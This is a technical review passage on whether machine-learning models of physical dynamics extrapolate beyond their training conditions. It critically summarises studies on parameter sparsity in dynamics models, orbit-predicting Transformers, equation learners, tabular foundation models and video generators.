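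Zero-shot models also struggle when a system changes its behaviour. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026), a model pre-trained on chaotic systems forecast several cycles of a simulated food chain accurately but failed over longer periods, and a newer version of Chronos did worse. Such a collapse can occur when a control parameter, a quantity that stays fixed during each run, takes a value outside the training range. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by changing what the model assumes about physical systems.

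## Does restricting what a dynamics model may depend on improve its predictions in new conditions?

Engineers who have run a furnace only at low heat may want to predict how it will behave at full heat. Extrapolating is risky because the furnace may pass a tipping point, a parameter value at which a system gains or loses an attractor or an attractor changes type. For example, a steady state can give way to a repeating cycle or to chaos.

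The Lorenz system has a control parameter ρ, which represents the strength of heating:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

At moderate values of ρ, the system eventually comes to rest in one of two states. A chaotic attractor appears at about ρ = 24.06, and the resting states become unstable at about 24.74. Trede and colleagues trained models on 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, then tested them on 30 values between 22.5 and 35.

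All the training systems share most of what such a model learns. Each system also has its own feature l, a learned number that adjusts every weight θ along a straight line:

θ = θ_c + l·θ_v

Here θ_c and θ_v are the same for all systems. The model never receives the control parameter ρ during training, but earlier studies found that learned features often track the true parameter. To predict behaviour at a new ρ, the researchers fit a simple curve to the training features, extend it to the new value, and run the model with the resulting weights. Fitting the curve requires ρ for the training systems, and extending it requires ρ for the new one, so their statement that the approach doesn't require explicit knowledge of the control parameter is true only of training.

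### Counting the spurious entries

The Jacobian of a system with N state variables is an N-by-N table. The entry in row i and column j measures how strongly the rate of change of variable i responds to a small change in variable j while the others stay fixed. At a resting state, the Jacobian's eigenvalues determine whether small disturbances grow or die out, and how quickly.

In the Lorenz system, ρ appears in only one of the Jacobian's nine entries, the effect of x on dy/dt. Near the resting states, the slowest-decaying disturbances shrink at a rate of 0.93 per time unit when ρ is 5, but only 0.07 when ρ is 22.5, the edge of the training range. A model that underestimates the rate there by 0.07 would therefore produce a false tipping point.

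Trede and colleagues consider a parameter p that affects only k entries in the real system. An unrestricted model lets its feature change all N² entries, so the other N² − k can wrongly come to depend on p. If one of these entries changes by ε per unit of p, its error at parameter value p is ε·p. The Bauer–Fike theorem then limits the error in the growth rates to a constant times the combined size of these errors. Because this is an upper limit, the error in the growth rates can increase in proportion to p, but it doesn't have to.

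With k = 1, there are 8 spurious entries for N = 3 and 1,599 for N = 40. N is the number of state variables, which can differ from the number of raw inputs. A video of a pendulum contains thousands of pixel values per frame, but a pendulum has only two state variables. A model can also have more state variables than there are measurements. The continuous-time models of the Lorenz system had 12 state variables, although the data had only three variables. If ρ still affected a single entry, the other 143 would be spurious.

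The proof assumes that training determines only the k entries that really depend on p and leaves the rest free, which is too pessimistic for many datasets. If a model wrongly made dx/dt depend on ρ, it would usually make errors at the training values of ρ too, and training would reduce those errors. As in the earlier counting argument, an entry is completely free only if the training data never vary in the relevant direction. More often, the data determine each entry imperfectly, and extrapolation magnifies the remaining errors.

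As N grows, the problem also gets harder more slowly than the number of spurious entries increases. If the errors in these entries are independent and equally large, their combined size, as the Bauer–Fike limit measures it, grows roughly in proportion to √N. Going from 3 variables to 40 multiplies the number of spurious entries by 200, but the combined size of their errors by less than 4.

### Penalising unnecessary dependence

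The first remedy is an L1 penalty on θ_v, which favours models whose feature changes as few weights as possible. The penalty doesn't apply to θ_c, so the dynamics shared by all the systems can be as complicated as necessary. In their experiments, Trede and colleagues always combine the penalty with a limit on the rank of θ_v, viewed as a table with one row per feature. With a single feature, the table has one row and its rank cannot exceed one anyway, so only the L1 penalty restricts the model.

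Each model is scored by how far the highs and lows of one variable, after the system has settled, are from the true ones. The plotted error is the median over ten models trained with each method.

On the Lorenz system, neural ODEs with and without the restrictions did about equally well inside the training range. The unrestricted models failed at the transition to chaos, while the restricted ones reproduced the true behaviour far beyond it. Recurrent networks gave a similar result: at ρ = 29, the restricted network correctly predicted chaotic motion, while the unrestricted one predicted that the motion would die out.

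### Separating position from stability

A single feature also links two quantities that may change at different rates. In the Lorenz system, the resting states are at x = ±√(8(ρ − 1)/3), so their distance from zero grows roughly as √ρ, while the Jacobian entry containing ρ grows in proportion to ρ.

A one-variable model shows the difficulty:

dz/dt = (1 + 2l) − (1 + l)z

The model comes to rest at z = (1 + 2l)/(1 + l), which is 1 when l = 0 and 1.5 when l = 1, and stays below 2 however large l becomes. Trede and colleagues prove more generally that if the Jacobian grows in proportion to the parameter, the resting state of a one-layer ReLU model approaches a fixed limit, and that of a tanh model grows at most logarithmically.

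The proposed remedy, feature splitting, uses one feature to control the weights that affect the Jacobian and another to control the constants that only shift the system. In the example, the resting state becomes (1 + 2l_pos)/(1 + l_dyn), which can follow any path because the two features can change independently.

They tested this on the Selkov model, which describes oscillations in the breakdown of sugar:

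dx/dt = −x + 0.1y + x²y

dy/dt = b − 0.1y − x²y

The control parameter b is an added constant, so it doesn't appear in the Jacobian. It affects stability only by moving the resting state to a point where the Jacobian's entries have different values. Working through the equations shows that the resting state is stable when b is above about 0.79 or below 0.42, and that the system settles into a repeating cycle between those values.

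The training data covered 15 values of b between 0.8 and 1.1, all with a stable resting state, and the test values ran from 0.3 to 0.8. Models with feature splitting predicted both the start and the end of the cycle. Models with one shared feature did much worse. Giving them a second shared feature didn't produce the same improvement, so the benefit of splitting came from separating the features rather than from having an extra one.

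Adding the penalty to feature splitting gave no consistent further gain on the Selkov model. On the Lorenz system, models still diverged with splitting alone, and the combination had the lowest error. This makes sense because the Lorenz parameter ρ changes the Jacobian directly and the Selkov parameter b doesn't. Both systems have at most three variables and fit the method's assumptions well, so they don't show how much the restrictions would help in a system with 40 variables.

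### How far can a model extrapolate?

Recurrent networks have another problem, because they predict the next state instead of its rate of change. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially at rate p and the model takes steps of 0.1 time units. Each step should multiply the quantity by e^(0.1p), but a model whose weights depend linearly on p may learn to multiply it by 1 + 0.1p. The two factors are nearly equal at p = 1 (1.105 and 1.1) but further apart at p = 5 (1.65 and 1.5).

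Trede and colleagues estimate this error by subtracting the identity matrix from the model's one-step Jacobian, squaring the result and halving it. In the example, the estimate is 0.005 at p = 1 and 0.125 at p = 5, fairly close to the true errors of 0.005 and 0.149. A user can set a tolerance and stop extrapolating once the estimate exceeds it. Neural ODEs don't have this problem.

The Lorenz system and the Selkov model are poor tests of this bound because the theorem's main error term is zero for both. That term is proportional to J₁², where J₁ is the part of the Jacobian that p multiplies. For the Lorenz system, the only nonzero entry of J₁ is off the diagonal, so J₁² is zero. For the Selkov model, J₁ itself is zero. Smaller errors remain in both cases, but a system in which p directly affects a variable's own growth rate would be a more demanding test.

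### When a parameter affects everything

The penalty is a poor fit for a parameter that changes many interactions at once. If warming speeds up every reaction in a chemical system, every non-zero entry of the Jacobian depends on temperature, and a model trained to change as few weights as possible may underestimate the effect. The choice of state variables also matters, because replacing them with mixtures can spread an effect on one entry across the whole Jacobian, just as rotating the axes can destroy the sparsity of a rule.

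Trede and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity assumption may not hold for all systems. They also require each parameter to enter the equations in only one form. If both p and p² appear, the model needs a feature for each, and the extra feature restores some of the freedom the restrictions were meant to remove.

### Robots that ignore their position

A model can also learn which inputs to ignore. On a uniform floor, a wheeled robot responds to its motors the same way wherever it is, so its position shouldn't affect its predicted motion. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Learned Dynamics by Learning Pseudometrics and Constraint Manifolds*, Lin, Chou and Berenson (2024) identify such inputs from data by learning a measure of distance under which two situations are close if the robot moves similarly in both. They remove any input that gets almost no weight in this measure,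 because it has little effect on the motion.

For a real two-wheeled robot, the learned weights were 0 and 0.04 for the two position coordinates, 1.72 for the heading, and 0.43 and 0.44 for the two controls. The researchers dropped the position coordinates and trained a Gaussian process, a standard method for fitting smooth functions, on the other three inputs. They did the same for a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) moving in a vertical plane, reducing its inputs from eight to six.

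They also learned physical constraints, such as wheels not sliding sideways, and moved each prediction to the nearest one that satisfied the constraints. The table gives the average total error over 40 steps for the robot and 100 for the quadrotor. The noise is random error that they added to measurements from the new region.

| Test in new conditions | All inputs | Position dropped | Position dropped, learned constraint |
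|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, no added noise | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Real robot, noise level 0.05 | 1.68 | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| Real robot, noise level 0.10 | 2.15 | 1.85 | 1.33 |
| Simulated quadrotor, no added noise | 87.9 | 66.9 | 64.8 |
| Simulated quadrotor, noise level 0.05 | 187.6 | 156.1 | 85.4 |
| Simulated quadrotor, noise level 0.10 | 216.1 | 181.8 | 90.2 |

Dropping position always reduced the average error, but by very different amounts. It cut the real robot's error by 44% without added noise, but by only 6% with a noise level of 0.05, where most of the improvement came from the constraint. The quadrotor's error fell by 24% without noise. Its speed, tilt and rotation had also left their training ranges, and the model still needed those inputs. The quadrotor's results varied widely between trials, with standard deviations from 44% to 111% of the average errors in the table.

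All the models also received a short recording from the new region before making predictions, so these tests are easier than extrapolating from the original data alone. Dropping inputs didn't reduce accuracy on familiar data. Lin and colleagues write that it made the quadrotor predictions slightly worse on that data, but the error they report fell from 17.6 to 9.4.

Using the exact constraints instead of learned ones reduced the quadrotor's error further, to 23.8 without noise. For the real robot, the textbook constraint was barely better than the learned one when there was no noise (0.68 against 0.70) and slightly worse at the highest noise level, perhaps because real wheels slip a little.

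This method works only if an input that has no effect in training still has none in the new conditions. If part of the new area were carpeted, position would matter there, and a model without position as an input couldn't represent the carpet's effect.

### Keeping the network away from the equation

Hybrid models add a neural network to an equation built from a function library. The equation is supposed to capture the dynamics that the library can express, and the network is supposed to capture the rest. But the network may also learn part of the dynamics that the equation should capture, and that part is then less likely to carry over to new conditions.

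*OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) shows how a neural network can overlap with the sparse equation it is combined with. The L1 penalty that keeps the equation sparse also shrinks the coefficients it retains, and the network makes up part of the difference. Suppose the true rule is the sum of two library terms that are uncorrelated in the training data. With an L1 penalty of 0.2 and a penalty of 1 on the squared size of the network's output, the best fit gives each term a coefficient of 0.8 in the equation. The network supplies another 0.1 of each, and the last 0.1 remains as error. Penalising the network's output reduces its share but doesn't stop the overlap.

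OrthoReg instead penalises the correlation between the network's output and each library term over the training states. This prevents the overlap but doesn't correct the shrunken coefficients.

In one test, three of the forces acting on a pendulum were missing from the library. In another, the models were trained on data from only one basin of the Duffing oscillator, and the library lacked the oscillator's cubic term. Richter and Kilbertus divide each squared error by the size of the true signal, so a model that always predicted zero would score about 1.

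| Test | Equation only | Hybrid with size penalty | OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with changed parameters, error in rates of change | 3,400 | 790 | 2 |
| Duffing oscillator in the unseen basin, error in forecasts | 11.0 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Duffing oscillator with changed parameters, error in forecasts | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The pendulum result is a large relative improvement, but its exact size is unclear because a second table in the paper gives errors of 941, 218 and 2.45 for the same setting. In both tables, OrthoReg does worse than predicting zero. Its equation matched the true terms much better than the other hybrid's did, but its forecast error on familiar data was about 12 times as high.

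The Duffing result doesn't show that OrthoReg found the second basin. A model that sent every ball to the wrong dip would be off by twice the dip's distance from the centre, which gives a score of about 4 once the balls are at rest. OrthoReg scored 4.9, which is slightly worse. Its results varied much less between runs than the other methods' did, so it mainly seems to have avoided the most extreme failures.

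OrthoReg also did worse than simpler methods when the library was a poor match for the system. On a heavily modified epidemic model, its error was 43 times that of the equation alone on familiar data and 7 times as high for new starting points, but about an eighth as high when the infection and recovery rates changed. On a predator–prey model, the three methods were nearly equal. On the pendulum, OrthoReg's advantages disappeared once the measurement noise reached a standard deviation of 0.1.

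### Adapting every weight

Restricting what can change may also prevent a model from adapting enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion*, make this objection to methods that adjust only a small, hand-picked part of a model. Their system, DynaDiff, generates a complete set of weights for each new environment from a short recording, usually ten frames long. To train it, they first collected 100 sets of weights from networks that already worked in each of the training environments.

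The tests used four simulated systems whose environments differed in quantities such as the Reynolds number, which governs how turbulent a flow is. The table shows average errors in environments not used in training.

| System | No adaptation | Best method that adapts a small part | DynaDiff | Separate network trained in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow past a cylinder | 0.159 | 0.082 | 0.065 | 0.038 |
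| Lambda–omega (a reaction–diffusion system) | 0.232 | 0.092 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 0.149 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Navier–Stokes flow | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.064 | 0.047 |

Adapting every weight worked clearly better on two systems, but the difference on the lambda–omega system was not statistically significant. The new environments came from the same grid of parameter values as the training ones, so most of this test may involve interpolation rather than extrapolation. Li and colleagues also report that DynaDiff beat all the alternatives in two tests where the training and test environments had very different distributions.

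Being able to change every weight can't by itself explain DynaDiff's success. An earlier method that also generates weights had an error of 29 on the Kolmogorov flow, compared with 0.149 for a network that didn't adapt at all. DynaDiff is also restricted, but by examples instead of an explicit rule. It learns to generate weights like those of networks that already work. Past a tipping point, a good model might need weights unlike those of any network DynaDiff learned from.

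## Do networks trained on physical data learn the law that produced it?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to other motions. For example, a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse, but the sun's pull on it still follows Newton's law. A network that accurately predicts familiar orbits might have learned Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law, or neither.

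### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions. Each came from a different solar system, with one to ten planets, a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. The simulations included the star's pull on the planets but ignored the planets' pull on each other. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token (the equivalent of a word in a language model), and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

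The network's predictions of orbits in new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of a forecast that assumes the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. In the first test, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and its predictions for the other positions were poor.

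The second test used the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone don't reveal how strong the force on it is. The researchers therefore included two true force values from every test system in the training data, so the network had to learn only the effect of distance. They then took five random samples of the network's predictions and ran a symbolic regression (a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers) on each.

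| Predictions | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The task was feasible, because the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities. That method looked up the two most similar training examples.

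Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. However, all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, however noisy. The table is therefore strong evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that they follow five other laws.

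They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other 440 points were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's state. To test for the state more generally, Vafa and colleagues designed an "inductive bias probe", which measures what a network's predictions depend on when it learns a new task from very few examples.

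1. Describe the state of the system with six numbers, which cover the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Create 100 small tasks. In each, the correct output is a different weighted sum of the six numbers, and there are 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, and run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of new inputs x and x′, calculate how similar the outputs are across the copies:

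I(x, x′) = −average of (m_k(x) − m_k(x′))²

where m_k(x) is the output of copy k.

5. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the two sets of similarities.

If two planets have nearly the same state, any weighted sum of the six numbers is nearly the same for both, so a network that works from the state should give them similar outputs on every task. The orbit network often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones. The researchers also trained a new network on two-body systems with more similar masses, but the result was no better. The force formula they recovered from that network was m₁/e^r, which at least decreases with distance.

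Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in 20 million games, and the networks' top choice was legal more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning to reconstruct the board, the networks often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. A network that only has to choose a legal move can treat two boards with the same legal moves as interchangeable. Similarly, a network that predicts positions doesn't have to compute forces if another method gives the right answer.

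### Four input numbers or two hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to three choices in the design of the orbit network.

The first is the use of tokens. Two neighbouring bins are almost the same place, but a Transformer represents each bin's token with its own list of numbers, and these lists are random and unrelated when training begins. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had published and tried to recover each bin's coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers in its list. The best weighted sum explained only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

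In a simpler test with sine waves, the quality of this internal map depended mostly on the number of bins and the amount of data. The fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Lengthening each token's list of numbers beyond about eight hardly helped.

Giving the network raw coordinates avoids this problem, but in long forecasts errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the best noise level, networks using raw coordinates predicted orbits better than those using tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

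These changes improved the predictions but didn't lead the network to compute forces accurately. That depended on the third choice, the number of past positions it received. With 100 positions of two coordinates each, the network has up to 200 input numbers. Newton's law needs only the last two positions, or four numbers. If the time step Δt is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

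The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0), in units where the star's pull at that distance is 1, with a time step of 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull reduces the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network that receives only the previous and current positions has to compute the pull in some form to predict the next one accurately.

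With a long history, it can fit an ellipse instead. If the star is at (0, 0), every point (x, y) on a planet's orbit satisfies

r = p − A_x·x − A_y·y

where r is the distance to the star, and p, A_x and A_y are constant for that orbit. Three positions are enough to find the three constants, and the other 97 help to average out errors. The network can then continue the ellipse without computing a force.

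Liu and colleagues tested which method each network used by trying to read the relevant quantities from its internal activity with weighted sums.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Input numbers | 4 | 200 |
| Variation in force explained | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| Variation in ellipse parameters explained | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| Accuracy of long predictions | lower | higher |

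Each orbit in their dataset depends on only three numbers (its size, elongation and orientation). A list of 200 coordinates is therefore highly redundant, like the readings from the building's 1,000 temperature sensors, and different rules can fit it. Shortening the history removes most of the redundancy, and with it the advantage of fitting an ellipse.

The extra inputs left the choice of rule more open, but they also gave the network information that made its predictions more accurate on familiar orbits. Random errors in the last two positions are multiplied by about 2.2 in the straight-line part of the next prediction, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages such errors out.

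Liu and colleagues probed the force-based network's internal activity but didn't test it on unfamiliar kinds of orbit, and they describe its advantage out of distribution as speculation. The probes are also limited evidence. As Vafa and colleagues point out, several different quantities may be readable from the same network, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses.

Two limits in the training data give reason to doubt that the force-based network would work everywhere. First, every training orbit had a star of the same mass, so the star's mass was a frozen input, and the network can't infer it from two positions. Given the same two positions around a star twice as heavy, the network would receive the same four numbers and predict the same next position, with only half the true pull. It would need at least a third position to infer the mass, so two would not be enough for the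 data of Vafa and colleagues, in which star masses varied tenfold. Second, the training orbits stayed between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the star. Outside that range, the network would have to extrapolate the force itself.

### Networks built from the parts of formulas

Another approach is to train a network that can be read as a formula, and then test it outside its training range. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, built such a network, called an "equation learner". Some of its units compute a sine or cosine, some multiply two numbers, and others pass a number on unchanged or apply a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). An equation learner can build new terms by combining its units in successive layers, whereas SINDy only weights the terms in a fixed function library.

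An L1 penalty removes most of the connections during training. For the last 5% of training, the researchers turn the penalty off so that it no longer shrinks the remaining weights, but keep the removed connections at zero. They train many networks with different settings and choose one with both low error on held-out data and few active units.

They prefer few units because, they argue, the simplest formula that fits the data is most likely to be the right one, and the right formula works everywhere. For example, 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 differs from cos(x) by at most 0.0014 between −1 and 1, but at x = 6 it gives 37, while cos(x) is 0.96. Choosing the formula with fewer units would favour the cosine.

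Martius and Lampert compared the equation learner with ordinary tanh networks, whose units apply another S-shaped curve. In the tests below, inputs went up to twice as far from zero as in training, or 1.5 times as far in the row marked "near". On data from the training range, both methods had errors of about 0.01, the size of the noise.

| Task | Equation learner | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.016 | 0.364 |
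| Robot arm with 3 joints | 0.028 | 0.369 |
| Robot arm with 4 joints | 0.018 | 0.415 |
| Robot arm with 5 joints | 0.036 | 0.346 |
| Formula with a product of three inputs | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Same formula, no cosine units | 0.011 | 0.40 |
| Pendulum on a moving cart, near | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Pendulum on a moving cart | 0.180 | 0.195 |

The equation learner's error on the robot arms stayed low as the number of joints increased, although the longer arms also had more training data. More inputs didn't prevent good extrapolation when the network's units matched the sines and cosines of summed angles that describe the arm's geometry.

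The last four rows show two ways the method can fail. For the formula with a product of three inputs, nine of the ten runs found an approximation that used cosines. The selection rule would have chosen the true formula, which was simpler, but training didn't find it in those runs. Removing the cosine units solved the problem. For the pendulum on a cart, the network couldn't represent the divisions in the true equations. Its error was more than three times the tanh network's just outside the training range, and far outside that range the two did about equally badly.

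Another test is a counterexample to the argument for simplicity. The true formula contained the product of one input and a cosine, which required at least six active units. The method selected a formula with five, which approximated the product with a sum of a sine and a cosine. This formula extrapolated well over the tested range, but it is a different function and would eventually give wrong predictions beyond that range.

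A preference for simple formulas also did not help with the measured X-ray energies of chemical elements, which follow no exact short formula. It led to a rule in which energy grows with the square of the atomic number. This rule captures the main trend but omits the corrections that heavy elements need, so Martius and Lampert chose a formula by its fit alone instead.

### Forty points from outside

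Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) added division to the equation learner in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*. They also used some information about the test range. At regular intervals during training, they gave the network random inputs from that range, without the correct outputs, and penalised very large outputs and negative denominators.

With division available, the typical error for the pendulum on a cart fell to 0.06, compared with 0.18 for a tanh network, although one of the ten runs did very badly. The learned equations could also be used to control a simulated cart. After two 20-second trials with random movements, one for training and one for choosing the formula, the system could usually swing the pole up and balance it, even though an upright pole was far outside the training data.

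Sahoo and colleagues found that choosing the simplest well-fitting formula often failed for complicated targets. They also tried choosing the formula that fitted best both inside and outside the training range, using 40 correct outputs from outside it. This reduced the typical error for five of eight randomly generated target formulas and made no difference for the other three. When they had these 40 points, taking simplicity into account as well made the choice worse.

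They suggest that the number of units is a misleading measure of simplicity. For instance, training may find a long formula that equals the true one by a trigonometric identity, and so extrapolates perfectly, but counting units penalises it. The 40 points were useful because wrong formulas usually have very large errors outside the training range, so a few examples are enough to reject them. A few trajectories from the second basin of the Duffing oscillator similarly helped the recurrent networks of Göring and colleagues.

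### Why tanh networks go flat

The tanh networks in these comparisons fail in a predictable way. A tanh unit computes tanh(wx + b), which gets close to 1 or −1 when wx + b is far from zero. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that the output of a tanh network with one input therefore approaches a constant as x increases. Every unit in the first layer approaches a constant, so the second layer receives nearly constant inputs and its outputs approach constants too, and so on up to the final output. The gap between the output and its limit shrinks exponentially as x increases. The same holds for sigmoid units.

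The proof doesn't establish how soon the output flattens, because that depends on the weights. A unit with a weight of 3 is almost flat at x = 1, but one with a weight of 0.1 is still changing at x = 20. The argument also extends to networks with many inputs, because along any straight line the output depends only on the distance travelled. The output therefore flattens in every direction, though possibly at different values. In a ReLU network, the output eventually becomes linear in that distance instead.

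Dakhmouche and Gorji tried to improve extrapolation by combining sigmoid networks of different depths, so that the parts of the model would vary more in behaviour. The table shows average squared errors outside the training range.

| Function | Standard network | Combined network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

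The combined network did better on three functions, but its error was about four times as large on tanh, which flattens just as a standard network does. By the paper's theorem, the combined network must also flatten eventually, because it is a sum of functions that flatten, so its advantage can last only for a limited distance. Consistent with this, the combined network reduced the error on real electricity data by 23% over the shortest forecast window but by only 1% over the longest, which was four times as long.

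### Matching the units to the law

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) added units that suit the problem, rather than removing units. They replaced half of the ReLU units in each layer of an ordinary network with units that either square their input or leave it unchanged. They trained this network on polynomials of degree two and three for inputs between −1 and 1, and tested it between −2 and 2. It did much better than a network with only ReLU units.

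They explain this in terms of simplicity. The simplest way for a ReLU network to fit x² is with straight line segments, which don't follow x² outside the training range. If the network also has squaring units, the simplest fit is x² itself. As in Goodman's grue riddle, which rule is simplest depends on the available building blocks. Xu and colleagues had already shown that a network made entirely of squaring units can extrapolate quadratics. The mixed network is more practical because the designer doesn't need to know in advance which units will help.

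Zhang and colleagues then made the same change to a Transformer that predicted the motion of simulated balls. From three frames, with each ball's position and radius given as numbers, the model predicted the next 29. The test balls were larger and faster than any in training. Both the standard and modified Transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the modified one had lower test errors, both for a ball falling along a parabola and for two balls colliding.

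The parabola has a very simple rule when written in terms of past frames. With a time step of 0.1 and gravity of 9.8, each new height is exactly twice the current height, minus the previous height, minus 0.098. This holds for every speed and every ball size, and it requires no squaring. Collisions are harder. If two balls with masses m₁ and m₂ approach at velocities v₁ and v₂, the first leaves with velocity

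((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

which contains a division that squares and sums can't reproduce exactly. In the example that the researchers plotted, both models were accurate until the balls met, and the modified one was closer to the truth afterwards. It is probably a better approximation to the collision law, not a recovery of it.

The paper also gives conditions under which a network would learn the hidden variables that generated its data. It considers a learner that minimises the total polynomial degree of its computations. Such a learner never gains by working out the hidden variables first if it has only one task. When it has many tasks, and the sampling favours those that are simple in terms of the hidden variables, it recovers these variables, though their order and signs may differ.

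This result may be hard to apply because more than one set of quantities could count as the hidden variables. For example, a planet's current position and velocity determine its orbit, but so do the parameters of the ellipse and the planet's place along it. Which description makes the tasks simpler depends on the tasks.

### A test on 316 equations

The tests so far used a handful of laws, whereas *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) used data from 316 physical equations. It tested four tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on large numbers of tables so that they can fill in missing values in a new table without further training. It compared them with six methods trained separately on each equation, including ordinary networks, decision trees and Gaussian processes.

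The tabular models generally ranked highest, both inside the training range and in a region extending twice as far from its centre. But the differences between methods shrank outside the training range, where the researchers describe the models as "converging on a common failure". Ranks don't measure the size of the errors, so the model that ranks first on an equation can still predict it badly.

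A damped oscillation, like that of a weight bouncing on a spring with friction, illustrates the failure. Tenachi and colleagues gave the models 200 exact measurements from the first two seconds and asked them to predict the next four seconds. All four tabular models reproduced the oscillation where they had data, but their predictions flattened to a constant within about half a cycle after the data ended. Two models' predictions settled near zero, the value to which the true oscillation decays, so they were roughly right in the long run even though they missed the motion in between.

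One model's predictions formed several wave-like bands, but these are weak evidence that it had detected the rhythm, because the predictions matched many time-shifted copies of the true curve better than the curve itself. When the researchers shifted the curve by 201 different amounts and ranked each version by how well it matched the predictions, the unshifted curve came 98th.

The study also tests whether the models' errors depend more on the number of inputs or on the number of independent combinations of those inputs. A physical law can't depend on whether someone measures length in metres or feet, so a law with several inputs can often be rewritten with fewer. Kinetic energy, for example, depends on mass and speed, but the units alone require it to be a constant times mass times speed squared. If the models used such relationships, their errors should depend on the number of independent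 combinations that remain after accounting for units.

For every model, the error instead followed the number of columns in the table, and for most models the number of combinations added little. The best model had its largest lead on equations that units determine completely, but all 26 are simple power laws, which may explain the lead. The models don't receive the units, so it isn't surprising that they can't use them. Still, the result is direct evidence that these models' errors depend on input dimension even when the law has a simpler description.

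The out-of-range test may add to the effect of having more inputs, because the shift it creates grows with the number of inputs. It doubles the range of every input at once, so about half of a typical test point's inputs lie outside their training range. The models usually have to extrapolate in one or both inputs when there are two, and in about four when there are eight. The study included no method that searches for formulas, so it doesn't show how an equation learner would do on the same 316 laws.

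### Video models and simple mechanics

A video generator has to work out the positions of balls from thousands of pixels, which is harder than receiving them as numbers. Bingyi Kang and colleagues (*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024) trained video generators on simulated clips of balls that moved and collided according to known laws. The generators were accurate for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, where they tended to imitate the most similar training clips instead of applying a general rule. Zhang and colleagues based their parabola and collision tests on this study but replaced the pixels with numbers.

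Commercial video generators have since become much more convincing. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) notes that Google's Veo 3, when prompted for a basketball bouncing downstairs, can produce a clip that respects gravity and conserves momentum. Such clips are weak evidence that the model has learned the law, however, because bouncing balls are common in ordinary video. Text prompts add another difficulty, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) illustrates with a falling apple. The apple may fall because the model has learned how objects move, or only because the prompt mentioned falling.

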